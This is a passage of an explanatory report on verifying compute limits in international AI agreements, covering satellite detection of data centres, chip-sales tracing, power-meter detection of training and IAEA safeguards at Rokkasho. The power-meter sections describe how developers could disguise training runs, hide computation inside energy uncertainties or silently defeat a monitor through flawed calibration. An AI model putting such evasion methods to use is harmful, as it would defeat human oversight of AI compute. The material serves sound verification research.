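About 103 of those megawatts are IT power, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. Each of the site's Nvidia chips needs about 2.06 kilowatts, including servers and networking, so a building can hold 50,000 of them. Each chip is about as fast as 2.5 H100s, which gives 127,000 H100-equivalents per building. The whole site comes to 824 megawatts and just over a million H100-equivalents, at a cost of $31.2 billion.

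If the estimate is off by a factor of up to 1.4 in either direction, the site's IT power could be anywhere from 590 to 1,150 megawatts. The estimate is probably much more accurate than that, because the companies have published figures. In September 2026, Oracle told investors that it had delivered six buildings with 618 megawatts, exactly six times the figure Crusoe had reported for one.

Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete in an image from 24 March 2026, although fewer cars stood outside them than outside the first two. A month later Oracle said that only 200 megawatts were running, so Epoch AI moved its estimate of their opening date to late May. Epoch AI has no such confirmation for the last two buildings, and assumes that they opened around 1 November on the basis that they took about as long as the earlier ones.

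Images are better at exposing premature claims. In April 2025, the developer Khazna announced that the steel structures of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. An image taken 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. In January 2026, Epoch AI found that xAI's Colossus 2 had about 350 megawatts of cooling, far too little for the gigawatt Musk had claimed, according to the technology site 3DTested.

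### How much the survey has found

Epoch AI's survey began in November 2025 with 13 American sites, which held about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). Koopmanschap and Barten still used that figure in July 2026, when they wrote that Epoch AI had located 15% of 20.2 million AI chips. By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI put its coverage at 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%.

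Coverage roughly tripled in a year, largely because the survey added many more sites. The 15% figure is therefore a poor guide to how many data centres outsiders could find if they tried. The survey still leaves out most sites that opened before 2024, and Epoch AI thinks many sites below 100 megawatts are missing.

Analysts have had more success tracing chips to owners. Epoch AI had linked 15.7 million (78%) of the same 20.2 million chips to a particular company, mainly through sales figures. It attributed another 1.12 million to China as a whole. The remaining 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners.

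### Heat seen from space

Thermal images can help show whether a finished data centre is in use, as they did for xAI's turbines. In January 2026, the satellite company SatVu released a thermal image of a bitcoin-mining campus in Rockdale, Texas, with pixels 3.5 metres across. According to Lagonsin's *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas* (2026), SatVu said the heat from chillers, transformers and electrical yards showed which sections were active. The article gives no meter readings to check this claim against, and SatVu sells the images.

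At that resolution, one of the 5.5-metre fans on Google's cooling towers in Omaha would be only one or two pixels wide, so analysts would still need ordinary images to count equipment. SatVu's images are also a poor guide to exact temperatures, because its HotSat-2 satellite detects mid-wave infrared. To measure sea surface temperature accurately, for example, satellites need two channels at longer wavelengths to correct for water vapour in the air, according to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026). Satellites with those channels take much coarser images.

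Drones can provide a closer view than satellites. The data company SynMax surveyed Abilene with a thermal drone and examined the heat exchangers, which carry heat away from working chips, to tell which buildings were in use and which merely had power. But a bitcoin mine gives off as much heat as an AI data centre that uses the same power, so heat alone cannot distinguish the two.

### How detection weakens as sites get smaller

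In 2025 the researcher Joshua Clymer built a classifier to recognise data centres in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it identified every data centre above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four smaller ones (3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts). They do not say how many larger sites he tested or how often the classifier mistook another building for a data centre. Without a false alarm rate, its success on the larger sites is hard to interpret, because a program that labelled every building a data centre would also identify all of them. Four misses are also too few to establish the smallest size the classifier can detect, since a classifier that found half of all small sites would miss all four one time in sixteen.

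Koopmanschap and Barten used these results, equipment catalogues and building statistics to work out how detection weakens with size.

| H100-equivalents | Power | What a satellite or aircraft can see | What utility records show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Large halls with rows of cooling equipment | One of the utility's largest customers |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a chiller plant, unusually large for the building | A large, steady load, like that of a smelter, paper mill or bitcoin mine |
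| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, like those on a hospital or supermarket | A load like that of a hospital, hotel or cold store |
| 100 | 100 kW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | One of millions of similar customers |

Detectability drops most between 10,000 and 1,000 H100-equivalents. A site with 10,000 fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs the cooling of a much larger one. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building is suspicious. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as neighbouring buildings.

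Aircraft take sharper pictures than satellites and can photograph a building from the side, but their pictures still show only the outside. A foreign state that has no permission to fly over the site and no access to utility records would have to rely mainly on satellites.

The evidence behind all this is thin. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10,000 figure depends on Clymer's analysis alone, and that intelligence agencies may do better. They cite no detection trials for aircraft or power records. There is also some evidence that large sites can be harder to recognise than Clymer's results suggest. Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious fans outside, yet according to Epoch AI it can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips, enough to draw more than 10 megawatts. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips are packed more densely. Recognising a data centre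 in a chosen image is also easier than searching a whole country, and the Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images poorly suited to finding sites from scratch. Deliberate concealment makes sites of every size harder to detect.

Better chips will make the limit less useful even if it is correct. A site's cooling needs depend on its power use, and each megawatt supports more computing every year. Epoch AI expects a fifth building in Omaha to provide 401,000 H100-equivalents from 79 megawatts in 2028. At that rate, a 10-megawatt site would provide about 50,000 H100-equivalents, five times as many as in Koopmanschap and Barten's table.

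### What self-supply hides and reveals

A developer with its own power plant may not appear in a utility's records, but the plant is easy to see. By September 2025, images of Abilene showed five gas turbines in place and five more under construction. According to Cleanview, Crusoe had already ordered ten turbines in December 2024 and applied for an air permit in January 2025, eight months before the first building was running.

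Other power sources would be visible too. A new gas pipeline leaves a strip of cleared land while crews are laying it. A 100-megawatt data centre that ran only on solar power would need roughly ten square kilometres of panels, as well as batteries. A fab would be even easier to spot. Koopmanschap and Barten believe nobody can currently build one for advanced AI chips in secret, because these fabs have to be so large and complex.

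The power plant does not have to be next to the computers. In August 2025 SemiAnalysis counted 119 chillers in an image of Colossus 2, enough to cool about 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, but saw no turbines or substation. The electricity was to come from xAI's turbines across the state line in Southaven. Cleanview says they send it over medium-voltage lines. An analyst who required a visible substation would have rejected a site that is now the world's largest AI data centre by computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* puts its capacity at 1.1 million H100-equivalents.

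### Why sales records are the larger loss

These visible objects help an overseer find large sites. Sales records also cover small ones, because a thousand chips add the same amount to Nvidia's revenue whether they go into a huge hall or a few containers. The records give the overseer a total number of chips to look for, but not their locations. Vendors record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a company that assembles servers, and Epoch AI's *FAQ* for its ownership database says that tracking chips by country is outside the database's scope.

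Epoch AI estimates that its survey covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity. It can calculate this share only because it has a separate estimate of the total, based mostly on sales.

Amazon's Trainium2 chip shows how hard it is to estimate a total from known sites. Amazon owns the firm that designs its chips, so analysts can't count them from a supplier's accounts, as they count Google's from Broadcom's. In early January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Amazon had 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, according to the *Methodology* for its chip sales database. A month later Amazon disclosed that it had 1.4 million. Epoch AI had estimated from satellite images and company statements that two sites held about a million, but it had to guess what share of the total that was. Its revenue-based estimate for Nvidia's Blackwell chips was much closer, at 2.54 million against a disclosed 3 million. These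 are only two comparisons, and Amazon's chips may have been unusually hard to count.

Sales records also help estimate the most that could be hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million chips would still have no known owner after further tracing, so the largest secret cluster could contain roughly that many at most. If a developer had its own fab, this limit would rise by the number of undeclared chips the fab could have made.

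SpaceX is already a partial example. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its ownership database estimates xAI's chips from the capacity of its known data centres, whereas for Microsoft or Meta it starts from Nvidia's sales. If Epoch AI missed an xAI data centre, the chips there would be missing from xAI's total but would still be in Nvidia's sales figures, among the chips with no named owner. If SpaceX filled the same data centre with chips from Terafab, they would not appear in any outside company's sales.

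## Power meters: what electricity use reveals about AI work

Satellite images and gas bills can show roughly how many chips a site could run, but not what the chips are doing. A verifier with its own electricity meter inside the site might learn what kind of work they do and how many operations they perform. Four studies from the autumn of 2026 tested this and suggest that electricity use is a good guide to the kind of work, at least if the developer does not disguise it, but a poor guide to the number of operations.

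### Why training has a rhythm

When a developer trains a large model, thousands of chips work in sync. Each chip processes its own share of the data and calculates how the model should change. The chips then exchange their results, update the model and start again. Calculating takes much more power than exchanging results, so the whole cluster's power use rises and falls with each round, as Choukse, Warrier and colleagues explain in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*, a 2025 paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia.

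Each cycle of calculating and exchanging results takes about a second. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) modelled training with 0.5 to 1.5 cycles per second, in which power fell by an average of 30% during the exchange. The drop can be much larger. *EasyRider* (2026), which proposes a power supply to smooth these swings, gives the example of a training run on 50,000 GPUs that draws 35 megawatts while calculating and 7 megawatts while exchanging results.

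When chips serve users, each request causes a short burst of power use while the model reads the prompt, then lower use while it writes the answer. These bursts do not line up across chips, because requests arrive at irregular times and the software regroups them at every step. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence of this from cloud data centres. Servers that were training models peaked together and came within about 3% of their power limit, whereas those serving users left about 21% unused.

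### Recognising training on one chip

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings, taking 10 million readings a second. The recordings covered 17 open models, each in training and in use, and 25 workloads unrelated to AI. The researchers then built a classifier that sorted the recordings into models in training, models in use and non-AI work, mostly by the frequencies at which the current fluctuated. It was right 97% of the time on models it had not been trained on.

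Because the test used a single chip, the classifier could not rely on the rhythm created when chips in a large cluster exchange results. The clearest sign of training was a dip in current when the chip updated the model, probably because memory speed limits this step and leaves the arithmetic units with less to do. Serving users involves no such update. The classifier lost little accuracy when the researchers kept only one reading in 256, so the probe did not need to be so fast.

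Gargiulo and Kulp also tried to make training look like serving. A classifier not trained on the most effective disguise detected it only 48% to 88% of the time, but an additional rule raised this to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%.

The study used one chip and models of up to 21 billion parameters, so the classifier may not work as well on other hardware. To adapt it to another chip, a verifier would need recordings of known work on that chip. The verifier could buy an H200 to make these recordings, but it couldn't buy a chip that a developer makes only for its own use.

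### Comparing the current with declared work

A verifier could instead make its recordings on the developer's own hardware. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this on one H200. The developer declares what the chip will do, and the verifier records the current while the chip does it. Later, a monitor raises an alarm whenever the current differs from the recording. The monitor needs no examples of training to learn from.

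The declared work was reading prompts, writing answers and idling. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current, including periods of training. The monitor scored every five-second stretch by how much it differed from the declared work, and raised an alarm if three out of five consecutive stretches scored too high.

On the test day, Kimpson hid bursts of training, lasting from five seconds to four minutes, in periods declared as serving. The monitor detected all 188 bursts that Kimpson scored, typically within three seconds. That count includes 47 bursts that began while an alarm was already on.

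The monitor raised only one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. But the chip was idle for all but half an hour of that time, so the test is weak evidence about the false alarm rate while a chip is serving users, which could be as high as six an hour. Even at one every 8.8 hours, separate monitors on 100,000 chips would raise more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. A verifier would have to monitor chips in groups or check a sample of them, and Kimpson did not test a probe on several chips at once.

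An alarm means only that the chip is doing something undeclared. When the chip was doing undeclared work unrelated to AI, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which leads inspectors to investigate but does not prove a violation.

The method also fails if the recordings are flawed. Kimpson used one set of recordings to teach the monitor what declared work looks like and another to set the alarm threshold. When both sets contained only the writing of answers, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle, which a verifier would quickly notice. In another test, Kimpson left idling out of the first set but included it in the second. This raised the threshold so far that the monitor missed all 188 bursts. It also raised no alarms during declared work, so the verifier would have had no sign that anything was wrong.

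A developer could cause the same silent failure by training a model while the verifier makes its recordings, so inspectors would need to be present and know what the chip is running. They should also record on several days, because a monitor based on short recordings from one day flagged 29% of the same work on other days. Kimpson recommends testing the monitor on known training. The monitor that missed all 188 bursts also flagged only 0.17% of training conducted openly, so this test would have revealed the problem. However, a monitor can pass the test and still miss training that looks more like the declared work.

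### Detecting training from a whole building's power

Metering a building would be much easier than putting a probe on every chip. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested whether a building's meter could reveal training. They had no measurements from a real site, so they simulated one using Ko and Zhu's model of training and their own model of serving. Either one large training run or a serving job accounted for 90% of the AI load. Several small training jobs made up the rest, so the detector had to pick out a large run from among them.

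The rhythm of a training run can drift, because an overheated chip or a congested network link can slow the whole cluster. The detector therefore tracks the rhythm as it changes. It divides five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping 16-second frames and measures how strongly the power fluctuates at each frequency in each frame. It then looks for a strong frequency that changes only gradually from one frame to the next, a technique the researchers borrowed from sonar and the search for gravitational waves.

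The detector caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs and wrongly flagged 1% of the periods without training. A simpler test that looked for a fixed frequency caught 98% of runs with a steady average rhythm but only 23% of runs whose rhythm drifted moderately.

The meter needs to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. With one-second averages, detection fell to about a third, because each reading covered roughly a whole cycle and the highs and lows cancelled out. A utility's 15-minute readings would be useless for this purpose.

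A false alarm rate of 1% would also give a verifier about three false alarms a day from every meter, because a day contains 288 five-minute periods. The researchers cut this to about one false alarm in a thousand days by combining the evidence from a whole day. With that stricter test, they still caught 87% of day-long runs that used the most effective disguise they found. In a small experiment on a real chip, that disguise nearly doubled the computation needed to train a model to the same standard. Nobody knows whether the increase would be as large for a leading model.

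Work other than training can produce a similar rhythm. A developer that processes a large batch of documents overnight, for example, may run its chips in repeated, synchronised steps. Kimpson and colleagues also found that one chip's power controller produced a regular fluctuation, although it was slower than those from most training. They suggest that the verifier keep a list of such fluctuations for each building, which would require access to the equipment.

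The detector would be most useful at a site where the developer says it only serves users. If the developer may train models there up to some limit, the detector will also pick up the permitted training, so the verifier has to work out how much computation took place.

### From energy to operations

Reporting thresholds such as the 10²⁶ operations in Biden's 2023 order depend on the amount of computation. A meter measures energy, which is related to operations as follows:

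energy = operations × energy per operation + overhead

Overhead is the energy the equipment uses whether or not it is calculating. If the verifier knew the overhead and the energy per operation exactly, it could calculate the number of operations. Any uncertainty about the energy per operation makes that number uncertain.

Suppose a chip running at full capacity typically uses 100 units of energy a day, and the developer declares work that takes up half that capacity. Ignoring overhead, the declared work should use about 50 units. But if the verifier knows the chip's energy per operation only to within 10%, it has to accept any reading from 45 to 55. If the declared work actually used 45 units, the chip could have used another 10 on undeclared work without raising suspicion. At the typical energy per operation, 10 units is enough for a tenth of the work the chip can do in a day. A more accurate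 meter would not help, because the uncertainty is about how much energy the chip uses per operation.

Real chips are much less predictable than this. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured Nvidia A100 chips and found that the most energy-intensive operations used about 25 times as much energy as the least intensive. Most of the difference came from how many bits the chip used for each number. Even among 16-bit operations, the energy varied from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, depending mainly on the data. Overhead ranged from about 60 to 101 watts, after an allowance for measurement error.

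The researchers used these ranges to calculate the most computation that a developer could hide if every uncertainty worked in its favour. In the worst case, the declared work used 42% of the chip's capacity. Uncertainty about how much energy that work used could hide operations equal to 90% of capacity, and uncertainty about overhead could hide another 26%, for a total of 116%. The total can exceed 100% because capacity here means 16-bit operations, and the chip can perform simpler 8-bit operations twice as fast.

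This is an upper limit, and a real developer might not be able to reach it. In an experiment, the researchers hid computation equal to 0.41 of a chip's capacity. If the verifier has only the power readings and has confirmed the number format of the declared work, the most a developer could hide is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16 of a chip's capacity. Each further check or assumption lowers the upper limit.

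| What the verifier knows or assumes, in addition to the rows above | Most computation that could be hidden, as a share of capacity |
|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| The energy the declared work needs, from re-running it on the verifier's own chips at the same clock speed | 0.34 |
| Hidden work needs at least as much energy per operation as the AI computations the researchers measured | 0.071 |
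| The chip was warm and in use throughout, so its overhead was never at the lowest level | 0.059 |

The improvement from 1.16 to 0.34 depends on knowing the clock speed of the developer's chips, because chips use more energy per operation at higher speeds. No independent method of checking clock speed is ready for use, and without one the limit stays near 1. The verifier's chips must also use almost the same energy per operation as the developer's. Several A100s agreed to within 2% or 3%, but if the verifier had to use another company's chips, its estimate might contain much larger hidden errors. The researchers calculate that the limit would then be about 0.54 instead of 0.34. A developer that makes its own chips could avoid this problem by giving the verifier some of them.

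The difference between the top and bottom rows would matter a great deal for a reporting threshold. Under the 2023 order, a developer would have had to report a cluster that could perform 10²⁰ operations per second. If the A100 results applied to that whole cluster, the developer could hide 10²⁶ operations in about ten days at the 1.16 limit, but would need more than six months at the 0.059 limit. However, Kimpson and colleagues calculated these limits for one chip, and nobody has yet worked out how to extend them to a cluster, where the developer can divide the work among many chips.

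A meter further from the chips adds another uncertainty, because the power supplies in between waste some electricity. *How AI Load Swings Reduce Datacenter Power Conversion Efficiency* (Joshi, Alenezi and colleagues, 2026) found that power supplies waste more when the load swings once a second than when it is steady. With a swinging load, a rack would draw about 1.7% more electricity for the same average power at the chips. At a site where racks draw 100 megawatts, the extra electricity is enough to run about 1,700 H100s.

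The verifier could also use meters just to count how many hours each chip ran. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing this total with the time the declared work should have taken. Suppose 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, ran for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours, and the developer declares 10²⁵ operations. At 40% of the chips' top speed, this work would take 6.9 million chip-hours, nearly the whole total. But at 50%, it would take only 5.6 million, leaving more than a fifth of the chip-hours unexplained. The verifier would therefore need a good estimate of how efficiently the developer can work.

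### Where to put the meter

If a developer owns the generator, the wiring and the racks, no outside company meters its electricity. The verifier has to install its own meters, and where it places them determines what it can learn.

The generator is a poor place to look for signs of training. Gas turbines have difficulty following rapid swings in demand, and *A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers* (2026) concludes that sites with their own generation often need a mix of energy sources to cope with them. Batteries can absorb the swings, so a developer has a good reason to install them even if it has nothing to hide. With the power supply proposed in *EasyRider*, for example, a rack's power can drop by 80% almost instantly while the electricity drawn from the grid changes gradually over tens of seconds. A meter between the generator and such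 equipment would record little or no trace of training's rhythm.

To detect training, the verifier needs a meter between the batteries and the chips. It could also meter the batteries, because they have to charge and discharge in time with the training. If the batteries are inside the racks, the meter has to go there too.

| Position of the meter | What it can show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
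| Generator | The site's total electricity use | Batteries can smooth out the training rhythm |
| Cable to a data hall, after any batteries | Whether a large training run is under way | Only simulations have tested this |
| Rack or server | The same for a smaller group of chips, and how many hours they worked | Many more meters to install and seal |
| Chip | Whether one chip is training or departing from its declared work | Thousands of probes, and close access to the hardware |

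Some smoothing happens even closer to the chip. NVIDIA has added controls to its GB200 products that limit how fast power can change and how low it can fall. An external meter can only measure power after these controls have smoothed it. None of the four studies measured a chip from this generation, so nobody knows how much the controls would weaken detection.

The verifier also has to make sure that no electricity bypasses its meters. Baker and colleagues recommend tamper-evident packaging monitored by cameras, and inspections for hidden cables and unmetered backup generators. These inspections matter more at a self-powered site, where the developer owns every generator and cable. The verifier could compare its meter readings with outside evidence, such as a gas supplier's records, and with the amount of cooling equipment. If the site burns far more gas than the metered electricity requires,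 inspectors should look for an unmetered cable.

Developers may object that the meters could reveal their secrets. The concern is reasonable because Gargiulo and Kulp cite research in which outsiders used a chip's physical emissions to work out a model's design. A building's meter that takes two readings a second should reveal far less than a probe that takes millions. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors read the meters only on site and under supervision, and that the developer open a random sample of meters to check for hidden functions.

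Even with well-placed meters, a verifier would probably need other evidence. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a system that combines power readings with cameras, inspectors, network monitoring and re-runs of declared work. If these checks left too much doubt, the developer would have to switch off the chips, and the verifier would monitor them to make sure they stayed off. Meters are well suited to this monitoring because a chip cannot calculate without electricity.

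### Why the results need a trial at a real site

The two studies that detected training from real measurements each used a single chip, while the study of a whole building used simulated data. The single-chip results don't simply scale up, because the rhythm in power use is much stronger in a cluster. When Kimpson and colleagues trained a model on one A100, the rhythm changed the chip's power use by only about 0.4%.

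The simulation's model of training has some support. Ko and Zhu based it on published measurements and say its results broadly agree with public data and the experience of data centre engineers. The model of serving is less certain, because Kimpson and colleagues built it themselves and have not compared it with measurements. If real serving has its own regular pattern, the detector will raise more false alarms than the simulation predicts.

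Better data would help, but *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026) notes a lack of open data linking particular AI jobs to detailed power readings. Large operators treat such data as a business secret. Vercellino and colleagues have published readings taken ten times a second from H100s, including training jobs spread over as many as 16 servers. Researchers could run the detector on these readings now. But the readings come from the chips' own sensors, so they leave out the batteries, cooling and wiring between the chips and a building's meter.

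A proper trial would place meters at several points in a working data centre and record the chips' own readings at the same time. The developer would first serve users for several weeks without training anything, so that researchers could count false alarms, and then carry out training runs of known size. Kimpson and colleagues plan to measure real training on many chips with an external meter, but do not yet have the hardware. A developer does, and a government could require such a trial before relying on meters in place of more intrusive inspections. At least one trial should take place at a site with its own generators, because results from a site on the grid might not apply to one that must balance its own supply.

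## Rokkasho: how inspectors account for material in a plant its owner runs

A verifier who puts meters between a developer's batteries and its chips needs a legal right to enter the site and a way to draw conclusions from the readings. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) have long had both in nuclear plants whose owners make, measure and store their own plutonium. The most demanding of these plants to inspect is at Rokkasho, in northern Japan.

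### From supplied items to all material in the state

The IAEA's early safeguards depended on suppliers, much as chip export controls do now. Under its rules from the 1960s (INFCIRC/66), inspections covered particular items, such as a reactor that one country had sold to another and the plutonium it produced. The seller usually made inspection a condition of the sale. A country that mined its own uranium and built its own reactor had no seller to do this, so the IAEA had no automatic right to inspect the reactor. India, Pakistan and Israel still have agreements of this type, and the IAEA can inspect a reactor that India built for itself only if India offers it for inspection.

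*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) notes that using customs records to track AI chips has the same weakness, because a country can avoid the records by making the chips itself.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, removed this dependence on a foreign seller. Members without nuclear weapons must accept a comprehensive agreement based on the model INFCIRC/153. It covers all nuclear material in peaceful use anywhere under the state's control, whoever produced it. The state must keep its own accounts and report them, and the IAEA checks the reports. Inspections therefore continued when Japan and others built their own fuel plants. They could still fail if a state hid a whole plant, as Iraq later did.

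In return, the treaty promised these states access to peaceful nuclear technology and committed the nuclear-armed members to negotiate disarmament. Each state also gained some assurance that its neighbours were not building a bomb. The model agreement also limits inspectors. It confines routine inspections to agreed points in a plant and requires inspectors to protect commercial secrets.

The agreement covers diversion to weapons or "for purposes unknown", so the IAEA only has to find that the state cannot account for the material, not prove what it was for.

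This bargain is an imperfect precedent for AI because the treaty doesn't require comprehensive safeguards in the five countries it recognises as nuclear-armed. Those five include the United States and China, where most leading AI developers are based.

### A plant whose customers own it

Japan's agreement follows the INFCIRC/153 model, according to the Nuclear Material Control Center, which carries out inspection work for the Japanese government. The Rokkasho plant belongs to Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited, whose main shareholders are the electricity companies that send it their spent fuel. The plant chops up the fuel, dissolves it in acid and separates the plutonium and uranium. It then mixes the plutonium with uranium and turns the mixture into a powder for making new fuel.

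The first reprocessing plant that the IAEA inspected, at West Valley in New York in 1969, had customers who were more independent than Rokkasho's. Ehinger and Johnson (2009), in *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards*, explain that the contracts guaranteed how much material the plant would recover, so the customers, which were electricity companies, sent agents to watch the measurements. The agents recorded their own readings and later sent samples to their own laboratories. The IAEA based its procedures on theirs. At Rokkasho, the customers own the company that takes the measurements, so more of the independent checking falls to inspectors.

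Rokkasho has not started commercial operation. Aomori Prefecture (2024) reported that construction was about 99% complete and tests with spent fuel about 96% complete at the end of July 2024. But the company has postponed completion 27 times, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (2026). The national government stands by the current deadline of March 2027, while the prefecture's governor says the plant will definitely miss it. In September 2026 the company was still preparing an amended design application, according to a record of a Nuclear Regulation Authority review meeting, *日本原燃株式会社 設工認申請の対応状況に係る審議結果* (2026).

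The company plans to recover its first 0.6 tonnes of plutonium between October 2027 and March 2028, and to reach 3.2 tonnes a year by fiscal 2030, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho* (2026). Inspectors have therefore used their equipment there during tests, but never at full output.

### Checking the design before the cells close

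Once a reprocessing plant has handled spent fuel, its main cells are too radioactive for people to enter. Inspectors at Rokkasho had to learn the layout before then, because a pipe missing from the drawings could carry plutonium past all their instruments. The IAEA began planning for the plant in 1987.

Inspectors could not check every pipe. Ehinger and Johnson report that the inspectors examined the most important features completely and a random sample of the rest. They traced critical pipes, looked again inside randomly chosen cells just before workers closed them for good, and scanned the layout with a laser so they could check for changes later.

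Inspectors also needed the tanks calibrated. An instrument calculates the volume of liquid in a tank from its pressure, and the relationship between the two depends on the tank's internal shape. The operator therefore added known amounts of liquid and recorded the pressure after each addition. The plant has hundreds of tanks, but just under 100 mattered for safeguards. For the most important of these, inspectors observed three complete calibrations.

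Tests before the plant handled any spent fuel exposed a serious flaw in the tank used to measure dissolved fuel. Metal sheaths around its pressure tubes trapped air bubbles, which caused false readings, even though the Japanese had built and tested an exact copy of the tank beforehand. The IAEA asked the operator to cut the sheaths away, which was slow and expensive. If nobody had noticed the flaw, the readings for fuel entering the plant could have been wrong for years.

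An owner may not want to hand over detailed drawings of its plant. Ehinger and Johnson recommend keeping the most sensitive ones on site under both IAEA and government seals, so that neither side can open them unnoticed.

### Following the plutonium

Nobody can weigh the plutonium inside a spent fuel assembly, so the reactor's operator calculates the amount. At Rokkasho, cameras and radiation detectors follow each assembly from the storage pond to the machine that cuts it up. The first accurate measurement comes after the fuel dissolves, when the plant's operator multiplies the volume of solution in the input tank by the concentration of plutonium in a sample.

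The IAEA and the Japanese government have their own pressure instruments on the 12 most important tanks. In tests, these instruments measured volume to within 0.05%. For another 80 vessels, inspectors mostly receive a copy of the signal from the operator's sensors. Software compares the amount of liquid leaving one tank with the amount arriving in the next, and raises an alarm if the pattern differs from normal operation.

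The operator also owns the sampling system. A needle draws solution into a vial, which travels through a pneumatic tube at 20 metres a second. To make sure nobody swaps the vials, inspectors installed sensors along the tubes to track each of their vials and time its journey. The vials go to an on-site laboratory that the IAEA shares with Japanese government inspectors.

At the end of the process, the operator packs the powder into canisters. Detectors measure each canister's radiation to estimate its plutonium content, a scale weighs it to within 0.042%, and a camera reads its number. The canister then goes to a store with two separate monitoring systems. One uses cameras overlooking the storage pits, and the other combines radiation detectors at the entrances, another camera and a metal seal on the back door. If both systems show that nothing has left, inspectors have little need to measure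 the canisters again.

Throughout the plant, the operator should declare its figures before it sees the inspectors' readings, because otherwise it could adjust its figures to match. This is hard to do when both sides use the same equipment. Most systems at Rokkasho originally had few protections against tampering, and adding them later was expensive. Ehinger and Johnson conclude that it might have been cheaper for the IAEA to own the equipment, although there isn't always room for two sets.

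The plant has more than 50 measuring and monitoring systems and about 70 surveillance cameras. Inspectors also work from an office on the site, and Ehinger and Johnson consider trained people in the plant more valuable than any of the equipment.

### What a 1% error can hide

Inspectors use these measurements to calculate a material balance:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

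The shipments include waste as well as product. If nothing is missing, the difference between the recorded and measured inventories should be zero, but measurement errors push it above or below. Inspectors have to decide how large a difference is suspicious.

The IAEA judges a loss against the significant quantity, roughly the amount of material from which someone might be able to make a nuclear bomb. For plutonium it is 8 kilograms.

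For planning, the IAEA assumes that the material balance at a reprocessing plant has a standard error of 1% of the plutonium processed. Rokkasho's throughput at full capacity is usually put at roughly 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, so the standard error would be 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities.

Suppose inspectors will accept a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the errors follow a normal distribution, they should raise an alarm when the unaccounted material exceeds 1.645 standard errors, or 132 kilograms. A loss of exactly 132 kilograms would trigger this alarm only half the time, because errors would push the result below the threshold as often as above it. The smallest loss that inspectors have a 95% chance of detecting is another 1.645 standard errors larger, for a total of about 3.3 standard errors, or 263 kilograms.

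If someone removed one significant quantity over the year, the chance of an alarm would be 6%, barely more than the 5% chance if nothing were missing.

The same calculation gives a much better result for a small plant, because the amount needed for a bomb doesn't depend on the plant's size.

| Plant | Plutonium a year | Standard error at 1% | Smallest loss reliably detected | Significant quantities |
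|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karlsruhe, Germany (closed in 1990) | 300 kg | 3 kg | 10 kg | 1.2 |
| Rokkasho, planned for fiscal 2030 | 3,200 kg | 32 kg | 105 kg | 13 |
| Rokkasho at full capacity, scaled up from that plan | 6,400 kg | 64 kg | 211 kg | 26 |
| Rokkasho at full capacity, usual round figure | 8,000 kg | 80 kg | 263 kg | 33 |

### Frequent balances and other checks

A yearly balance is also slow to reveal a loss. At Rokkasho, the IAEA's approach is to verify the plutonium inside the plant about every ten days. If the plant processed 8,000 kilograms of plutonium evenly over the year, each ten-day balance would cover about 222 kilograms. With an error of 1%, or 2.2 kilograms, inspectors could reliably detect a sudden loss of 7.3 kilograms, slightly less than one significant quantity.

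Real balances are less precise because inspectors must also verify how much plutonium is in the plant at the start and end of each period. The error in those figures does not shrink when the period is shorter. Some of the plutonium is in columns and evaporators where nobody can measure it directly. The operator built scale models of this equipment to develop formulas for estimating its contents.

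Frequent balances also detect sudden losses much better than slow ones. Someone who took 8 kilograms over a year in equal amounts would remove only 0.22 kilograms per balance, a tenth of the standard error. Inspectors can add the balances together to look for a trend. If the errors in 36 balances were independent, they would partly cancel, and the standard error for the year would be about 13 kilograms. Even then, inspectors could reliably detect only losses of 44 kilograms or more. If an instrument always read 1% too high, the errors would not cancel, and the total error would be back at 80 kilograms.

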